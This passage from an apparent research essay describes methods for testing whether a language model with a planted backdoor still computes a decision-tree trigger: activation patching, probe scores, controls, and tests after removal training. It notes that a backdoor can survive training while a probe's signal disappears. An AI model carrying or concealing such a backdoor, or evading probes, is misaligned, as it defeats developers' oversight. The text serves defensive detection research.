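| Age other than 45 | Non-male users without a premium account | Nobody |
| Employed | Single men with a doctorate | Married men without a doctorate |
| Premium account | Non-male 45-year-olds with a secure connection | Non-male users of other ages without one |

Changing the user's gender can also turn the trigger on or off, depending on whether their other traits satisfy the men's half of the tree or the other half.

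The best pairs to patch are pairs where neither prompt triggers the backdoor. Suppose the source prompt describes an unemployed single man with a doctorate, and the target prompt describes an employed man without one. The tester copies only the activations at the education line from the source to the target. If the model combines the conditions according to the tree, it should treat the target as an employed man with a doctorate and write "surprise". The patch can't have transferred a decision to write "surprise", because the source prompt didn't lead to one.

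*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) shows why this precaution is useful. The study tests whether a model uses the intermediate result when it applies two functions in sequence, by patching activations from one such problem into another. The effects differed clearly depending on whether the intermediate result was visible in the activations. But in one arithmetic task, patching mainly made the source problem's final answer more likely, so the patch may have carried that answer along with the intermediate result.

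The order of the lines also helps. In Järviniemi's prompts the education line comes before the employment line, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the education line's activations can't contain anything about employment. They can contain the date, age and gender, so the two prompts should share those. The lines also need to have the same number of tokens in both prompts, which would be easy with made-up yes-or-no attributes.

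Patching the education line before the first layer is equivalent to rewriting it. In later layers, the patch should stop working once the line's information has reached other positions, so patching at each layer shows where this happens. For each patch, the tester records the model's behaviour and the score of a probe at the final token, which was fitted beforehand on unpatched prompts.

If $\Delta_i(x)$ is the change in the score when condition $i$ goes from false to true for user $x$, then for each of the four conditions at the bottom of the tree the tester can calculate

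$$G_i = \overline{\Delta_i}(\text{its own branch}) - \overline{\Delta_i}(\text{the other branches})$$

where the bars denote averages. If the probe reads only a weighted sum of separate conditions, each condition shifts the score equally for everyone and $G_i$ is zero. The tester should also look at each of the other branches separately, because a rise in one and a fall in another could cancel out.

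The behaviour needs more careful interpretation because the model either writes "surprise" or doesn't. A weighted sum with a threshold could make a doctorate matter only for users near the threshold, who might happen to be the employed men. Employment and premium accounts are a better test because their effects should reverse, which no weighted sum can produce.

| Effect on the probe's score | Effect on the behaviour | Likely explanation |
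|---|---|---|
| Only where the tree predicts | Only where the tree predicts | The model combines the conditions, and may use the signal the probe reads |
| Only where the tree predicts | None | The model combines the conditions but does not use the result here |
| The same in every branch | Only where the tree predicts | The probe reads separate conditions, and the model combines them elsewhere |
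| None | Only where the tree predicts | The probe misses the signal the model uses |

Even the first row doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on the probe's signal, because the patch could affect the behaviour and the signal independently. To check, the tester patches the education line as before but resets the final token's activations along the probe's direction to their original value. If "surprise" disappears again, the effect passes through what the probe reads; otherwise, the model has another route.

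In the language-switching experiments, the behaviour could begin with the next word, so a single position could control it. An explanation of a topic runs to many words, and the model can look back at the user's biography before each one, so changing only the first token of the answer may have no effect. To check for this, the tester could apply the same change at every token of the answer, or block attention from the answer to the biography and see whether the backdoor still works.

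The test also needs controls. Patching the date or location should change nothing, and neither should copying the education line from another user with the same degree. Another useful control is to run the same patches on a model trained on a different tree, which should respond to different changes.

### When the behaviour has been trained away

After Järviniemi trained the model to give only normal explanations, it almost never wrote "surprise", so an intervention had no visible behaviour to switch off. But his measure may have missed a remaining effect, because he only checked whether the letters "urpr" appeared in the first 300 tokens when the model always chose the most likely next token. If the trigger still raised the probability of "surprisingly" from 1% to 10% at some point in a sentence, the word would not appear. The tester should compare the probabilities directly, by giving the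 model the same partial explanation for triggered and untriggered users.

The model could also express the information in a different answer format. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), language models answered some yes-or-no questions about cause and effect incorrectly, although probes could read the direction of the effect with at least 94% accuracy. When the models chose between options A and B instead, their accuracy was close to 100%. A signal that seems unused may therefore affect a kind of answer the tester didn't measure. Comparing the probabilities of all possible next words before and after an intervention would catch effects that nobody thought to look for.

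If these measures show nothing, the tester can still test whether the model *computes* the trigger by using the probe's score as the outcome. They patch one line of the biography and check whether the score at a later layer changes only in the branch where that line matters. This would be much more informative than the probe's 85–90% accuracy, because a model that represents only the separate conditions would fail the test.

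The tester can also copy activations between the model before and after the removal training. In one direction, the tester copies the later model's activations for a triggered user into the earlier model while it processes an untriggered user. If the earlier model writes "surprise", the activations still contain the information its later layers use to produce that word. In the other direction, the tester copies activations from the earlier model into the later one. If "surprise" returns, the later model's later layers can still act on the signal. Both results depend on the two models still representing information in the same way, which is plausible after light fine-tuning but not guaranteed. The earlier model might also combine the trigger conditions itself if the copied activations supply them separately. It is therefore best to copy only the component along the probe's direction and compare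 the effect with that of a random direction.

A tester could also retrain the model to write "surprise", using only examples of employed men, for whom the outcome depends on whether they have a doctorate. If the behaviour also returns for married unemployed men and for non-male users who meet the trigger conditions, the model probably still had a signal for the whole tree. The original Llama should not generalise this way after the same training. This test can show that the signal was available to the model, but not that the model was using it before the retraining.

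When none of these methods finds an effect on any output, the tester should conclude only that the model does not use the signal on the prompts tried. The model might use the signal on other prompts, and no finite set of prompts can rule that out.

### When detection is enough

A detector can be useful even if the model never uses the signal the detector reads. Antoun and colleagues point out that detecting a backdoor and editing it are different tasks. Their attention features would be good for flagging triggered prompts. Anthropic's defection probes also detected the sleeper agents' triggers, though there was no evidence that changing the activations along the probes' directions would have stopped the models from writing vulnerable code.

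A causal experiment would add little if the only aim is to flag prompts and the detector has been accurate on realistic ones, including near misses. It matters more when the model or its inputs may change. If the detector reads only a by-product of the backdoor, further training could remove that by-product but leave the backdoor intact, and the detector would then fail without warning.

If causal tests show that the backdoor behaviour depends on the signal a probe reads, later changes to the model are less likely to remove that signal while keeping the behaviour. The probe can still fail, because a model with two copies of the signal can stop using the one that the probe reads. Developers should therefore retest any detector they rely on whenever the model changes, even one that reads a causal signal.

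Detection alone is not enough to remove the backdoor, because editing a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour may do nothing. It is also not enough to establish what the model is doing. Järviniemi already knew which users satisfied the tree and could have identified them by running a few lines of code on the biographies. He used the probe to find out whether the model was still tracking the trigger, and accurate detection can't settle that.
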